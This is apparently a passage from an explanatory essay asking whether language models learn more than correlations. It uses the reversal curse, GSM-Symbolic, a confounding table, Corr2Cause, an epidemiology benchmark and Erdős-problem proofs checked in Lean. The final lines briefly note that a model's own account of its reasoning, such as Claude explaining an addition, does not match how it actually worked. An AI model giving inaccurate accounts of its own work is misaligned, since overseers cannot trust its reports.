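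This is good evidence that models store some facts as records with a key. The word "correlation" describes it less well, because correlation has no direction. A table of co-occurrence counts has the same entry for the composer and her work whichever comes first, so a model that used such a table wouldn't have the problem, although one that used an n-gram table would.

The failure concerns facts stored in the parameters. Models can easily reverse "A is B" when it appears in the prompt, since attention can find either name from the other. The training corpus usually contains well-known facts in both orders. A reasoning model may also work around the problem by recalling candidates and checking each in the direction it knows, which would improve its answers without changing how it stores the facts.

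### Word problems with new numbers

Many models from 2023 and 2024 scored very well on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems that had been public for years. The models might have been solving the problems or recognising them. To find out, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic in 2024 by turning some of the problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers.

One version of a problem might say that Maya buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9, and another that Omar buys 7 boxes of 15 and gives away 23. The steps are the same, so somebody who can solve one can solve the other. But the models' accuracy varied between versions and was often lower than on the original wording. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. If the problem mentioned that five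 of the pencils were a little shorter than the rest, for instance, models would sometimes subtract the five.

A model that had only memorised the original answers would have failed on nearly all the new versions, and most models still solved many of them. The smaller drops are hard to interpret. Familiar wording probably helped with the originals, but 7 × 15 − 23 is also slightly harder to calculate than 4 × 12 − 9, and a model that calculates unreliably will make more mistakes with harder numbers. Adding an irrelevant remark is a better test because it doesn't change the calculation. Every number matters in most schoolbook problems, so text supports the rule "use all the numbers", which is wrong here. Like the first cipher results, these results describe the models of their time.

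### One table, two opposite effects

Critics who say that language models find only correlations often add that correlation isn't causation. An example shows what the difference amounts to. Suppose that 1,000 patients have the same disease and half of them take a drug. A hospital records who recovers and whether a certain condition, X, is present:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
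| X absent | 95 of 100 recover (95%) | 360 of 400 recover (90%) |
| X present | 200 of 400 recover (50%) | 40 of 100 recover (40%) |
| all patients | 295 of 500 recover (59%) | 400 of 500 recover (80%) |

Whether the drug helps depends on what X is. Let X be a severe form of the disease that doctors diagnosed before the treatment. They then gave the drug mainly to patients who were likely to do badly anyway. Severity is a confounder, something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. The right comparison is between patients with equally severe disease, weighted by how many there are of each kind, which is 500:

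everyone takes the drug: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

nobody takes it: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

The drug raises the recovery rate by 7.5 percentage points.

Now suppose X is a dangerous drop in blood pressure that the drug often causes, and a coin toss decided who took the drug. Correcting for X would be a mistake, because the drop is part of what the drug does. The bottom row therefore gives the answer, which is that the drug lowers the recovery rate by 21 points.

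Every frequency in the table is the same in both cases. More patients wouldn't help, because the missing information is how the numbers came about. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question: what one sees, what would happen if one did something, and what would have happened if things had been different. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, answers on the first level do not determine answers on the other two.

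The theorem doesn't rule out causal knowledge in a model trained only on text. Unlike a table of patient data, a text corpus includes sentences such as "doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients first", reports of randomised trials, repair manuals and explanations of why bridges collapse. People intervene in the world and write down what happened, and a model that learns to predict their reports can pick up the results of experiments it never carried out.

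### Reciting causes and working them out

In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Matej Zečević and colleagues accept that text contains causal facts, but argue that a model that answers a causal question correctly has learned correlations between statements of those facts and is not reasoning causally. On their view, a model can say that altitude affects temperature because people have written that it does, not because the model has inferred it.

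This criticism is probably right about many answers, but most people also know that smoking causes cancer because they read or heard it. Learning a belief from others doesn't determine how someone can use it. The criticism can be tested on causal relations that nobody has written about.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues built a test of that kind, Corr2Cause, in the same year. It replaces familiar things with letters, so a model can't answer by recalling facts about them. A typical problem says that A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A and B are independent of each other. If A caused C and C caused B, A and B would be correlated too, and the same is true if C caused both. So A and B must both cause C, provided there are no hidden causes and no influences cancel out exactly. Here one can infer the direction of cause and effect from correlations alone, which is impossible with only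 two variables.

Jin and colleagues found that the models of the time did hardly better than guessing. Further training on such problems helped a great deal, but much of the gain disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the problems. Changing a variable's name from A to Z wouldn't affect a model that had learned the method of elimination, so the training had apparently taught narrow associations with the wording. This supports the sceptics, at least about those models. Reasoning models are now trained for tasks like these, which require a long series of eliminations, so a new test is needed to tell whether the result applies to them.

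### Whether models know how common things are

If language models stored the world's correlations, they should be able to give roughly the share of 45-year-old women who have diabetes. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models' estimates with ten large US datasets on subjects such as health, income, drug use and arrests. In one method, they asked questions such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and calculated the estimate from the probabilities of the answers. If "yes" had a probability of 0.01 and "no" 0.03, the estimate was 0.01 / 0.04, or 25%. In the other, they asked for the probability directly and had the model choose from a list of ranges.

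For yes-or-no questions, the score compares the model's average error with that of an answer that requires no knowledge, either 50% for everyone or a flat 0% or 100%, whichever of these comes closer:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error without knowledge)

A negative result counts as 0. The following invented case has three age groups of equal size:

| | True rate | A model | The average for everyone |
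|---|---|---|---|
| young | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| middle-aged | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| old | 30% | 40% | 15% |
| average error, in points | | 8.3 | 10 |
| score | | 44 | 33 |

The no-knowledge baseline here is 0% for everyone, which gives an average error of 15 points. The last column shows a predictor that uses the overall rate of the disease but does not account for how the rate varies with age.

The scores were low. With the first way of asking, the best openly available models averaged 22 on questions with one characteristic, such as age, and 17 on questions with two to five. With the second, they reached 41 and 33. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its reasoning model o4-mini did better on a selection of the harder questions, but not as well as a predictor that gives everyone the true average, which would have scored 46. Web search didn't help on 11 tasks where GPT-4.1 had scored 0.

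The method may partly explain the low scores. A model that treats "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" as a request for the single best answer will put nearly all the probability on "no", and will score close to 0 even if it has learned the rate. That would explain why asking for a number almost doubled the best scores, but not why they were still so low.

The models did best on four datasets, and the exact tables for three of them are on public websites. In a May 2025 version of the study, Plečko and colleagues suspected that these tables were in the models' training data. Their later analysis found no relation between scores and an indirect measure of whether a question had appeared in a model's training data, so memorisation may not be the reason.

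The benchmark result refutes the idea that a model absorbs the statistics of the world by reading enough about it. Although the models seem to lack these population statistics, they could still contain nothing but correlations, because the frequencies in text differ from those in the population. People write about the neighbour who wins the lottery and rarely mention the ones who don't have diabetes, so a perfect store of what co-occurs in text would also get many of these questions wrong.

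Plečko and colleagues argue that a model without the right frequencies can't be trusted on causes either. Calculating the drug's effect in the first version of the example requires knowing that half of the patients are severely ill, and a model that puts the share at a tenth will get a different answer. This is a fair warning against using language models to estimate effects from the population frequencies they have learned. It doesn't apply to answers that a model takes from reported experiments, since someone can know from a trial that a drug works without knowing how many people take it.

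### Problems that were open when training ended

The questions so far had answers that were already written down somewhere or that resembled familiar ones. The advantage of testing models on unsolved mathematical problems is that no document contains the solutions. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of these problems, and a website run by Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks which are still open.

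Listing a problem as open doesn't reliably show that it is unsolved or hard. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had found existing solutions by searching the literature, and experts at the company mistook this retrieval for discovery. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* also mentions the episode, and quotes the mathematician's warning that many of these problems are obscure. A problem may have been open for fifty years because nobody seriously tried to solve it.

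In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 728 that, according to Tao, did not simply come from the literature. A later case, problem 1196, is more relevant to the question of correlations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* quotes Tao on the model's argument, which revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of Markov processes. Both subjects are in the corpus, but apparently no text linked them in this way. The formal check of the proof was not yet complete when the article appeared.

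Single successes are hard to evaluate because companies announce them but not their failures. Companies also seldom disclose how many attempts they made, what these cost, or how much a human expert helped. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore fixed the problems and the budget in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark from Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Bloom chose the problems he considered most difficult and interesting from 652 open ones, on the condition that a solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

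One of the problems is to find the fewest colours needed to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know only that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark contains one conjecture for each number. Another problem has two parts, so the 65 problems yield 68 conjectures.

A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. The checking software also makes sure that the model has proved exactly the statement in question and hasn't added an extra assumption. The model works alone, without internet access, with a limit of 72 hours and $300 per problem. It can run code and algebra software and search 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022.

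OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October 2026. Many of these were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month, outside the rules of the benchmark. The training data of every model Epoch AI has evaluated ends no later than June 2026, before any of the solutions existed.

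Another project used problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but never published. In the project's second round, referees gave at least one of four AI systems a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems, Adamczewski and Bloom report. These problems were probably easier than unsolved ones, but they too had no published proof for the systems to look up.

### What an accepted proof excludes

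Astra's result of 2 out of 68 is small and has a large margin of error as a measure of its mathematical ability, but one success is enough to show that a system can produce a proof that was not in its corpus. A table of prepared answers could in principle contain any proof, as Block's imaginary machine shows, but training can only fill a model's table from the corpus, which didn't contain this proof.

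Looser retrieval, which returns the answer to the most similar recorded problem, doesn't work either. In ordinary conversation it is hard to detect, because a nearly right answer can pass for a right one. But Lean's kernel rejects a proof of a similar theorem, because it doesn't prove the conjecture. Lean can't check whether the formal statement captures what mathematicians meant by the problem, or whether the result matters, so for the benchmark Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch AI had formalised itself.

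Much of a model's solution to an open problem can still come from its training corpus. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Experts can take a long time to decide whether a proof contains a new idea. The model may well have retrieved the techniques and only arranged them in a new way, but finding an arrangement that works is most of the difficulty, and a store of techniques doesn't contain that arrangement.

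Trial and error could also account for part of the success. The model can try many ideas and use Lean to reject the failures, so even a model that guesses poorly will sometimes find a proof. But blind guessing can't explain the result, because a 1,000-token proof with only two options at each token has about 10³⁰¹ possible versions, far too many to try. Something has to steer the search towards promising steps, and the accepted proof doesn't show whether that is a general understanding of the subject or thousands of narrow rules about which step tends to follow which. Some of the work may also have happened outside the network, since the algebra software and the model's own programs can do long calculations.

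The failures are no easier to interpret. Mathematicians hadn't solved the other 66 conjectures either, and a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks a standard result that the argument needs. For some of the successful attempts, Epoch AI publishes a transcript with the model's written reasoning and the code it ran. A transcript can show which ideas the model tried and in what order, but not how the layers arrived at them. Claude's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 is a reason not to trust a model's own account of that process.
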